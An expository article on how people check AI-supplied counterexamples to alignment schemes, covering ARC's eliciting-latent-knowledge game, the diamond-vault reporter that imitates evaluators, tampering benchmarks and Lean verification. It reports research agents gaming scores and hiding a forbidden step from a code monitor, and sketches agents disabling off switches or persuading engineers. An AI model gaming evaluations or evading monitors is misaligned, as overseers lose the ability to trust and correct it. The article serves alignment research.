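# How humans check whether an AI-supplied counterexample to an alignment scheme is valid

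## Alignment schemes and the counterexamples AI systems offer against them

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. An alignment scheme is a proposed method for doing this, together with the claim that the method works under stated assumptions. In one simple scheme, a model predicts the outcome of each possible plan, people rate the predicted outcomes, and the system carries out the plan with the best rating. The assumptions might be that the predictions are accurate and the raters are careful. The claim would then be that the system behaves acceptably in every case where those assumptions hold.

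A counterexample to an alignment scheme is a case that meets the scheme's assumptions but in which the scheme fails. One such case shows that the general claim that the scheme works is false as stated, whereas even a million well-behaved runs don't rule out a disaster in the next one. The term comes from mathematics, where AI systems now supply counterexamples of great interest. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find one to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a map built from polynomials has an inverse, as Smithsonian Magazine reported in *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Many mathematicians had tried to settle the question, yet Zucker writes in *You Should Do a Breakthrough* that the counterexample was "easily verified", so people could believe the result without trusting the model.

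A counterexample refutes only the claim that the scheme's author actually made. The author can respond by adding an assumption that excludes the case, or by claiming only that the scheme usually works. Whether the weaker claim is acceptable depends on what people want from the scheme, and much of the argument over counterexamples in alignment is about what they want.

### The builder and the breaker

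The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, made the search for failing cases a working method. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes it as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who looks for a case in which it goes wrong. One person can play both parts. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes his own work as alternating between thinking up a plausible algorithm and thinking up a plausible story of how it fails.

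The ARC report considers an AI system that predicts what sensors will show. The system may have worked out facts that the sensors miss, for instance that a thief has tampered with the camera in a vault. The aim is to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions honestly about what the system has worked out.

1. The builder proposes a strategy: train the reporter on questions so simple that people are sure of the answers, and hope that it will answer harder questions honestly as well.
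2. The breaker proposes a test case, a concrete way the world might be. Here the AI system and the human both reason with Bayes nets (networks of variables joined by probabilities), but with different variables in each.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that case, one that translates the system's variables into the human's.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce. It works out what a human would believe after watching the same footage, and gives that as its answer.
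5. The builder can attack the breaker's case as implausible, by asking for more detail and looking for inconsistencies, or by arguing that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder's attack succeeds, the breaker has to find another case; otherwise the builder has to find another strategy. The breaker wins this round because both reporters give the same answers to every question in the training set and nothing in the strategy favours the honest one. Christiano and colleagues claim only that training might produce the bad reporter, which is enough under the rules of the game.

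The builder next proposes having a person operate the equipment, try to fool other people, and then label the results, since the person who plans a trick knows more about it than the audience. The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that reasons as well as anyone could using human concepts. It detects every trick a person could devise but misses tricks that depend on facts no person knows. The builder then adds AI assistants to help people learn those facts. The breaker replies that training capable enough assistants might take far more computation than training the original system, which would make the scheme uncompetitive.

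Most of this happens informally. The breaker first tries to defeat a whole category of strategies at once, and the builder fills in details only if that proves difficult. Either player may be vague to save time, provided they could be more precise if asked, much as a mathematician leaves a proof informal while expecting that someone could formalise it. Christiano and colleagues treat a vague counterexample that is hard to make precise as a warning that intuition has gone beyond what the argument supports.

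The standard rules out a strategy as soon as anyone finds a plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely that case is. One stated reason is that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability may break down soon afterwards and leave no time to develop another. The other is that the worst case should be quicker to study, since a researcher can think through a simplified example without waiting for experiments.

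People often object that the neural networks in these counterexamples are far tidier than any real network. Christiano agrees that real networks are messier but doubts that this helps the builder. He has seen no scheme that works because a network is messy, and he thinks a scheme that fails on simple reasoning will probably fail on complex reasoning too. His argument seems right if the scheme has to work however capable AI becomes. But a developer who only needs a scheme for next year's model could fully accept the counterexample and still use the scheme.

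The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later invited the public to take the builder's role. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a strategy that could handle every counterexample on a published list, so that the breaker would need a new counterexample. ARC added the counterexamples it posted during the contest to the list. It admitted that the rules were not fully precise and awarded the prizes at its own discretion, so the people who had written the counterexamples also decided whether a proposal had answered them.

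### Why ask an AI system to play the breaker

Thinking up cases where an alignment scheme fails is slow, and human researchers are likely to share blind spots. A capable AI system could search far more widely, but people need alignment schemes because they cannot yet tell whether to trust such a system.

An old proposal for using such a system is to have it only answer questions. Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, calls an AI system an "Oracle" if its owners have isolated it so that it affects the outside world only through answers on a single output channel. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) discusses this idea alongside the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, a system without goals of its own that builds theories to explain data and uses them to answer questions.

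An isolated Oracle can still influence people through its answers. A skilled one might persuade its readers to give it more freedom, or give advice that works to its own advantage. Armstrong offers two remedies. One is to guarantee that the Oracle shuts down before anyone reads its answer, so that it has no motive to manipulate them. The other is to let it choose only from a short list of answers that people already believe to be safe, but a newly invented counterexample is unlikely to be on such a list.

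A counterexample from an AI system (the AI critic) is useful because the human who decides whether it is valid (the reviewer) can check it without trusting the critic. If a claim covers every whole number, for example, the critic can return one number for which a short calculation shows the claim to be false. The reviewer then doesn't need to know the critic's motives or how it found the number. The forum post *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* builds a larger plan on the same principle, in which people get an untrusted system to produce programs they can interpret and verify, then use those programs to expand what they can verify.

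Checking work can be harder than producing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, alignment researcher Leike points out that encrypting a message takes much less work than breaking the encryption. Leike still holds that checking is easier than producing in academic research, including alignment research.

Mistakes about counterexamples also do less harm than mistakes about schemes. If a reviewer wrongly accepts a scheme from an AI system, developers may release something dangerous, whereas wrongly accepting a counterexample may lead them to drop a good scheme or spend months on a flaw that does not exist. If an AI critic knows of a real failure and doesn't report it, the developers are no worse off than before they asked, provided they do not treat its silence as approval. Mistakes about counterexamples still matter, because a critic with aims of its own could steer people towards a bad scheme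 by condemning the better ones.

All of this assumes that the reviewer can check the answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a range from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria and answers that experts agree on. On fuzzy tasks reasonable experts may disagree, and on the worst of them human judgement errs systematically. Training an AI system to satisfy its reviewers then does harm as well as good, because the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Humans may also be unable to evaluate some AI-written arguments at all.

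### What AI systems already do in alignment research

AI systems already carry out alignment research on well-defined problems with little human direction. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study published in August, describes automated researchers built from Claude Opus 4.8. They worked on ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obedience to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). Five agents tackled each failure in parallel. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, got a score from a separate evaluator and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the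 method had closed.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. As a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat them on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the automated methods, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result and the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

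The same study detected agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, so a good score still needs a check on how the agent got it. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the automated monitor that had to approve the code.

Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, and they cite the warning from Bowkis and colleagues as one reason. The qualifier "well-characterized" in their title is therefore important, but it is missing from the title of the version on Anthropic's research blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

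There is usually no benchmark to check a criticism against. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), one model reads a short proposal for alignment research and writes a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, and Claude Opus 4.5 acts as an expert critic of the plan. The critic is instructed to draw on its "general research taste", and no score of the kind Chen and colleagues used can show whether an objection based on taste is correct. Researchers have begun to grade such objections by hand. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes expert ratings of 951 critiques on AI safety and other subjects, 478 of them written by models.

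ARC's breaker refutes a general claim with a single case, which is not quite what the automated researchers or the critic of experiment plans were doing. When an AI critic does attempt this, how much a reviewer can confirm depends heavily on the form of the counterexample.

### Three forms of counterexample

Take a scheme whose author claims that an AI agent trained in a certain way will never disable its own off switch.

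A formal counterexample is a failing case written in mathematics or code, precisely enough that a reviewer can derive or compute the failure. One against the off-switch scheme might be a decision problem with a few states, actions and rewards, in which an AI following the training method's rule for choosing actions disables the switch.

In a toy demonstration, the failure occurs in a small simulated environment or training run, where the reviewer can observe it. The critic might supply a program that uses the proposed method to train an agent in a simple grid world, along with records of runs in which the agent blocks the switch.

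A failure story describes a counterexample in prose, as a sequence of events that leads to a bad outcome. For example, an agent learns that shutdowns follow complaints, starts hiding its mistakes from the people who might complain, and eventually persuades an engineer to disconnect the switch. Much of the breaker's work in ARC's game takes this form. A theorist who studies algorithms on networks can write down every node and link of a hard case, but a story about the world always leaves something out, as Christiano concedes. He also reports that a little inspection showed one of his own failure stories to require something impossible.

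## What has to be true for a counterexample to be valid

The claim behind an alignment scheme usually has the form "for every case x, if A(x), then S(x)." Here x is a whole situation, including how the AI system works inside. A(x) means that the scheme's assumptions hold in x, and S(x) means that the scheme succeeds in x. A counterexample is a case c where A(c) is true and S(c) is false, and one counterexample is enough to make the claim false.

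In the vault example of Christiano and colleagues, an AI system guards a diamond by searching for plans that end with the camera showing the diamond safe. Its builders also train a reporter to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", using only situations where the camera view matches reality. Suppose they claim that any reporter with a perfect training record will also be honest in use. A(x) is the condition that the training labels are true and the reporter gets all of them right, and S(x) is the condition that the reporter is honest in use. The critic's case is a reporter that reports what the camera shows. It makes no mistakes in training, but when a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show an old recording, it answers that the diamond is there.

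### The four conditions

A critic has to use the A and S that the proposers meant, and then show that A(c) is true and S(c) is false. Showing that S(c) is false takes two steps, because the critic must establish what happens in the case and also that the proposers would call it a failure. A valid counterexample therefore satisfies four conditions:

1. Right target: it attacks the claim that the proposers actually made.
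2. Assumptions met: the case is possible, and the scheme's assumptions hold in it.
3. Failure follows: the outcome really does result from the case as the critic describes it.
4. Outcome counts as failure: the outcome is a failure by the proposers' own standard.

A critic of the vault scheme could fail to meet any of these conditions. Suppose the critic shows that a guard watching the screen would overlook the tampering. The critic is right, but this doesn't refute the scheme, because the builders never claimed that a guard would notice. They wanted a reporter because guards miss things.

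Or suppose that the thief also struck during training, and the trick fooled the person labelling the data into marking the diamond as present. The screen-reading reporter now scores better in training than the honest one. This could be a serious problem in practice, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of it. If an evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that stays optimal for the training objective will imitate the evaluator instead of answering honestly. But the builders of the vault scheme assumed that the labels were true, and this case violates that assumption.

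Describing the tampered camera isn't enough to show that the reporter will be wrong, because an honest reporter would use what the prediction system had inferred about the theft and answer correctly in the same situation. The critic also has to say which reporter the training produced and why it could have produced that one.

Christiano and colleagues count an outcome as a failure only if the AI system understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. The system most likely knows this when it correctly predicts everything the theft would make the camera show but still denies that the theft took place. If the thief deceives the prediction system as well, the reporter's "yes" is an honest mistake and does not count. The standard also excludes borderline cases, such as a thief who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years,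 because it is unclear whether the diamond has been stolen.

### Likelihood and seriousness

None of the four conditions requires the case to be likely. In ARC's game too, a test case only has to be logically consistent and physically possible. A case where a thief tampers with the cameras still refutes a claim about every case, even if it happens once a century. If the builders claim instead that the reporter misses fewer than one theft in a thousand, the frequency becomes part of S, and a single missed theft does not refute the claim.

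A valid counterexample may also be trivial. If a reporter lies only about the colour of the vault door, that disproves the claim that it answers every question honestly, but the builders might reasonably ignore the counterexample. The mislabelled training data is not a valid counterexample, but it gives the builders a good reason to check whether their labels are correct.

People sometimes dismiss a case as silly when it breaks an unwritten assumption. Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". They set it aside because they expect realistic regularisation (techniques that push training towards simpler models) to prevent it. But if the training data come from earlier years, this reporter answers every training question correctly and refutes the builders' claim as worded above. Excluding it seems reasonable, but doing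 so adds an assumption to A, and a reviewer can apply that assumption consistently only once it is written down.

### The vault as a table

Two yes-or-no facts describe the whole case: whether the diamond is in the vault and whether it is on the screen. The honest reporter answers based on the first fact, and the screen reporter answers based on the second. The screen reporter is a simplified version of the human simulator, which is Christiano and colleagues' name for the bad reporter in ARC's game.

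| Diamond in vault | Diamond on screen | Occurs in training | Honest reporter | Screen reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| No | No | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| No | Yes | No | "No" | "Yes" |
| Yes | No | No | "Yes" | "No" |

A reviewer can confirm the failure by reading across the third row. A reporter of this kind answers "yes" or "no" in each of four rows, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible reporters. Training settles the answers in two rows, which leaves 2² = 4 reporters with a perfect training record, and only one of them is honest.

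The table proves that a bad reporter is consistent with the data, which refutes the claim that a perfect training record guarantees honesty. It doesn't show which of the four reporters would result from training by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. Christiano and colleagues concede that it is "not obvious which one gradient descent would find".

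Friedl and colleagues turned the same reasoning into a theorem. They describe the world with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show what affects what, including an agent's decisions and rewards. The theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training strategy does not favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce one that imitates the evaluator. The theorem assumes that the people and the agent divide the world into the same variables. It shows only that training is not guaranteed to yield an honest reporter, so it does not refute a builder who claims that training usually does.

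A builder can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by making training favor the honest agent. Researchers are still trying to do this. The method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) exposes a model to oversight of varying quality and conditions it on that quality, in the hope that the deployed model will answer as it would to an ideal evaluator.

### The vault as a training run

To find out which reporter results from training, someone has to train one. The smallest version is a program that adds two weighted signals, one from the vault and one from the screen. Each signal is +1 for a diamond and −1 for no diamond. The program answers "yes" if the total is positive. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent adjusts them.

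In training the two signals always agree, so the weights grow at the same rate. When the vault is empty and the screen shows a diamond, the signals cancel and the program has no answer. If the screen signal is twice as strong, worth +2 or −2, its weight grows twice as fast, so when the vault's weight has reached a, the screen's has reached 2a. With an empty vault and a diamond on the screen, the total is then −a + (2 × 2a) = 3a, and the program answers "yes", so training has produced the screen reporter. If the vault signal is stronger, the same training produces the honest reporter.

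A run like this can show that training finds the bad reporter, but only for the settings someone chose. The table was the same regardless of signal strength.

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a much larger version. Each example is a short Python program in which the vault is a list containing a Diamond object, and a robber and a protector take turns acting on it. Three measurements replace the camera: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the vault's code so that the other two measurements also look right.

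The training data held 5,000 trusted examples without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. In a tenth of the untrusted examples, all three measurements indicated a diamond that wasn't there. A language model fine-tuned only on the trusted examples was much worse at telling real diamonds from missing ones than a model trained on the true answers. So a model could learn the difference, but training on examples where the measurements matched reality did not reliably teach it. Four other techniques did better, but the paper describes them in one place as close to the model trained on the true answers and in another as well short of it.

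Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering by hand, so no AI system came up with it. They also call this dataset the least realistic of their four.

### The vault as a burglar story

In one possible failure story for this case, a company puts a far more capable system in charge of the vault, and its reporter passes every test. When a burglar gets in, the system searches through millions of plans and chooses the one with the best predicted footage. That plan uses a fact about transistors that no engineer knows to corrupt the camera's memory (a trick Christiano and colleagues suggest). The burglar isn't stopped, but the screen keeps showing the diamond. The reporter has learned to answer as a well-informed person watching the footage would, so it reports that the diamond is safe, and the company installs the same system in a hundred banks.

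The table supports one step in this story, that a reporter can pass every test and still be wrong. A training run can support another, that training sometimes produces such a reporter. Nobody has derived or observed the remaining steps: that the same thing happens in a much more capable system, that its search selects tampering over catching the burglar, and that no one at the company notices.

Each of the three forms therefore addresses a different claim. If the builders claim that a perfect training record guarantees honesty, the table refutes them. If they claim that their procedure produces an honest reporter, the critic has to run that procedure and catch it producing a dishonest one. If they claim that the scheme will keep working as systems become more powerful, only the story addresses that claim directly, and the story gives the reviewer the least to confirm. An AI critic could easily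 send all three together, and a reviewer who has confirmed the table might then believe the story for that reason.

### When people dispute whether a case counts

Even in mathematics, people who agree on every number can disagree about whether a counterexample is valid. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) explored this in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, which is set in an imaginary classroom. The pupils discuss a formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher proves the formula by flattening the solid into a network of triangles and removing them one by one, an argument the mathematician Cauchy gave in 1811.

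One pupil attacks a step in the proof. The teacher has said that removing a triangle always takes away either one edge, or two edges and a corner, but a triangle in the middle of the network can be removed without taking away either. The cube still satisfies the formula. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample because it refutes a step in the argument but not the conclusion, whereas a global counterexample refutes the conclusion. Similarly, a critic who refutes one of the reasons given for expecting an alignment scheme to produce honesty has shown that its proposers need a better argument, but the scheme may still work.

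Then another pupil produces a picture frame. Its four sloping pieces meet at mitred joints, so it has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, and V − E + F = 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. A pupil named Delta replies that a picture frame is not a polyhedron. Delta has already excluded a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside (V − E + F = 4) by redefining a polyhedron as a surface, and two tetrahedra joined along an edge (V − E + F = 3) by adding more clauses. To exclude the frame, Delta now requires that every point in space lie on some plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon. No plane through the frame's hole does this.

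Delta never disputes the arithmetic but argues each time that the case falls outside the assumptions, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. A classmate sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would make the formula true by definition and therefore useless. Defending the vault scheme by adding the assumption that training finds the honest reporter would be useless for the same reason.

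Even the arithmetic depends on what counts as a face. If the front of the frame is one ring-shaped face and the back is another, the corner joints no longer count as edges, and the count becomes 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. Bağçe and Başkent (2009) note in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* that the frame satisfies the formula when its faces are defined this way.

But changing a definition can be legitimate. As Bağçe and Başkent explain, a picture frame can be stretched into a doughnut, and the general formula for a single closed surface with g such holes is V − E + F = 2 − 2g, provided the faces themselves have no holes. With one hole, the result is 0. The original formula, V − E + F = 2, therefore holds for a solid with such faces if its surface is all in one piece, never touches itself and has no tunnels. Anyone can check these conditions without first counting corners.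 If an assumption rescues an alignment scheme, people should likewise be able to tell whether it holds without already knowing whether the scheme has succeeded.

Perhaps nobody who first stated the formula meant it to cover picture frames. Another pupil makes this point in a later passage of Lakatos, quoted in the forum thread *LAKATOS discussion*. The frame does not contradict the formula in the original sense of the words, so one can either dismiss the frame or agree to change the language. The teacher advises that "we have to agree on the meaning of our terms" if a counterexample is to be an objective criticism. For an alignment scheme, agreeing on terms is easiest before the AI critic replies, while neither side knows which definition will help it.

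### Which kinds of work people can evaluate

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score improved. In normal science, where he includes mathematics, they can run experiments or check a derivation. In conceptual research neither helps much, and people have to think about the work and argue. His main examples are philosophy and futurism, where he thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement than in the other kinds of research.

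Under this division, the vault table is formal work, the training run is an experiment, and the burglar story is conceptual work. Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating the first two kinds, because people are better at telling good work from bad in them. He would then use the automated experimenters to improve the evaluation of conceptual work, for example by testing whether a debate between two AI systems leads a judge to an answer that the experimenters already know and the judge does not.

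Readers of the essay objected that experiments depend on conceptual judgement too. One gave the example of two published figures for how long the body takes to reabsorb a neurotransmitter, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the measurements would only confirm both. This reader thought that one of the methods measures something other than reabsorption, and that somebody has to come up with that explanation. Carlsmith replied that his categories depend on how people can evaluate an idea, whatever kind of thinking produced it, and that an experiment could probably test this explanation once someone has suggested it.

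Both points apply to the small training run above. A reviewer could confirm every number in it without noticing that the strength of the screen signal decided the result. Once someone notices, they can confirm this in seconds by running it again with the strengths reversed.

Another objection was that people can often verify a gap that an AI system points out in research, but cannot verify its claim that nothing is missing. This is a much bigger problem when using AI systems to approve alignment schemes than when using them to find counterexamples.

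Another reader thought the three categories were a distraction because all that matters is how easy a result is to verify. Carlsmith agreed that this is what ultimately matters, but held that experiments and formal methods are among the main things that make verification easy. The vault example supports his view, with one complication. He classes ARC's report as conceptual research, although its central counterexample fits into a four-row table that is easy to check. The hard part is deciding whether those rows describe anything that would happen in a real AI system. Putting an idea into mathematics doesn't remove that difficulty, and Carlsmith also classes attempts to formalise what an agent is as conceptual research.

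## Checking a formally stated counterexample

The simplest formal counterexample is a witness, an explicit object such as a number, input or policy that shows a general claim to be false. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that, for n greater than 2, a sum of two or more positive nth powers can equal another nth power only if it has at least n terms. Fifth powers would then need five terms. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin ran a computer search and found a sum with four:

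27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. Anyone can confirm that by multiplying, without knowing how the search worked or whether its program had bugs.

The counterexample that Claude Fable 5 found to the Jacobian conjecture is also a witness. The conjecture had been open since 1939, according to *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026). It concerns polynomial maps whose Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. Every such map was supposed to have a polynomial inverse. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives the map in full. It sends a point (x, y, z) to the point (f₁, f₂, f₃), where

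f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reviewer expands the determinant and gets −2 everywhere, so the map meets the conjecture's assumption. The reviewer also checks that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), which means it can't have an inverse. At the second point, xy = −3/2 and f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. Checking the other coordinates takes about as long.

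Some witnesses would not be quick to check. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. If some number led into a loop that avoided 1, a reviewer could verify this by following the loop. A sequence that grew forever would also refute the conjecture, but calculating more terms could never confirm the endless growth, because the sequence might always turn back later. The critic would have to supply a proof. Similarly, a reviewer can run a small model of an agent and see it disable its off switch at step 40, but needs a proof that it will never accept correction again.

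### Failing inputs to wrong programs

Programming contests supply many false claims whose counterexamples are quick to check. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called REFUTE from 324 wrong programs that contestants had submitted, and asked language models for an input on which each program fails. They write the claim that a program is correct as "if H(x), then P(x)", where H(x) means that the input obeys the limits in the problem and P(x) means that the program answers correctly. An alignment scheme's claim takes the same form.

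In one example, a program has to pack the most valuable load into a bag that holds 9 kg. It always takes the item with the most value per kilogram first. The failing input is one item that is worth $8 and weighs 7 kg, and three items that are each worth $3 and weigh 3 kg. The program takes the $8 item, has no room for anything else, and returns $8. The three smaller items fill the bag exactly and are worth $9.

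A script confirms that the input obeys the limits, and then the wrong program and a correct one both run on it. If their answers differ, the counterexample is valid. Nobody has to understand the wrong program or ask the model for an explanation.

The best model that Sinha and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, found failing inputs for under 9% of the programs, although its contest rating implied that it could solve nearly half of the problems from scratch. Also showing it a correct solution raised the figure only to 9.3%. These results date from February 2025 and don't reliably indicate what AI critics can find today, but the method of checking is still valid.

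That method depends on two things that an alignment scheme usually lacks. The contest organisers had specified the limits on inputs precisely enough for a script to check them, and they had published a correct program for comparison. A person still had to use some judgement. Sinha and colleagues removed 21 submissions in which the author had planted an error, as bait for rivals, that only one unlikely constant would trigger. An input containing that constant is a valid counterexample, but finding it shows little about reasoning.

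### Training models to write counterexamples with proofs

When running a program isn't enough, the critic can send a proof that a computer can check. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. People or AI systems write each step of a proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects the steps. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can use.

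Language models have had far more practice at proving theorems than at refuting false claims. To produce false claims in bulk, *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) deletes an assumption from each of many proven theorems. For example, deleting "greater than 2" from "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" leaves "every prime number is odd", to which 2 is a counterexample. In general, the original theorem has the form "if H₁(x) and H₂(x), then C(x)". After H₁ is deleted, the model has to find an x for which H₂(x) is true and C(x) is false, and prove both in Lean.

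Deleting assumptions from some 322,000 theorems produced about 575,000 problems. Some have no solution, because a theorem may still be true without the deleted assumption. Li and colleagues therefore count a problem as solvable only once Lean has verified a counterexample.

One model proposed a candidate and a second wrote the Lean proof. Both then trained on their successful attempts and tried again. Because early successes were rare, Li and colleagues also gave partial credit. Any counterexample must violate the deleted assumption, since otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. For example, if the deleted assumption was that a number is greater than 2, the counterexample must be 2 or less. A proof that the candidate violated the assumption earned a fifth of the reward, even if the main proof failed. With partial credit, the models solved about 49% of held-out problems at the first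 attempt, compared with 43% without it.

Li and colleagues also tested the trained models on 1,058 problems drawn from textbooks of counterexamples. The models solved 222 at the first attempt, while the best existing prover solved 127. On 3,000 faulty Lean translations of true theorems, the models refuted 174 at the first attempt, compared with 111 for the best competitor. The second test is useful to a reviewer because a translation that a model can refute cannot express the true theorem.

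The reward has a gap because the second model has to prove only that some counterexample exists, and Lean does not check that the proof uses the candidate it was given. The model often ignored the candidate and found another. The general claim is still false in that case, but the candidate may not be a counterexample, so a reviewer who wants to learn from it should check it directly. Li and colleagues also made an error at one point in formulating the counterexample target, which they thank Terry Ding for pointing out.

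### Does the formal statement match the claim?

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, many of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the Xena blog, responded with *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which sets out four questions to ask about such code, especially if an AI system wrote it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
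2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard uses a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate statement match, the agreement between a formal statement and the informal claim it is meant to express. In his Lean code, the theorem is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

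An AI critic could send this as a disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean would correctly accept the proof, because the statement in the file is false. Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, so the disproof doesn't affect it. The counterexample fails the first of the four conditions for validity because it attacks a claim that nobody made. A reviewer who knows Lean would spot the missing assumption in two lines of code, but not by looking at the proof.

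The Lean code may also prove less than the paper claims. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code never states the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers. Buzzard has no particular reason to think the rest would fail his tests, but many of the papers are still untested.

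Some statements are too long to check by eye. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which still lacks the necessary definitions. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what its statement means. Buzzard has met no one who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it.

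Garbling the definitions in a true theorem often makes it false and impossible to prove, so a successful proof suggests that the definitions are right. A counterexample doesn't offer the same reassurance, because garbled definitions make a disproof easier, as the faulty Fermat statement shows. When an AI critic quickly refutes a claim that people had good reason to believe, a mistake in the formal statement is one of the first explanations to rule out.

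Even a successful proof is only modest evidence that a formal statement matches the intended claim, because a mistake can also make the statement trivially true. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. His version replaced the equation with a subtraction. Lean rounds negative results up to zero when it subtracts natural numbers, so the primes 3 and 3 passed as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. Trying the number 20 was enough to expose the problem, since 3 + 3 is not 20.

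Reviewers can make this comparison more systematic by running it in both directions, as *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes. They match each assumption in the Lean statement to a condition in the paper, then match each assumption and each part of the conclusion in the paper to its counterpart in Lean. On the faulty Fermat statement, the word "positive" would have no counterpart. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a tool that shows the two versions side by side and marks anything in the Lean code that the paper leaves unstated, so an author can confirm the match without reading the Lean proofs.

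A published counterexample can also come with such a comparison. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) refutes several conjectures in algebra and includes a table of which results its Lean code proves as stated and which in another form. The code proves the main theorem as stated. One Lean definition requires each point of a network to have at least 7 connections where the paper requires 5, but every point in the paper's networks has more than 7.

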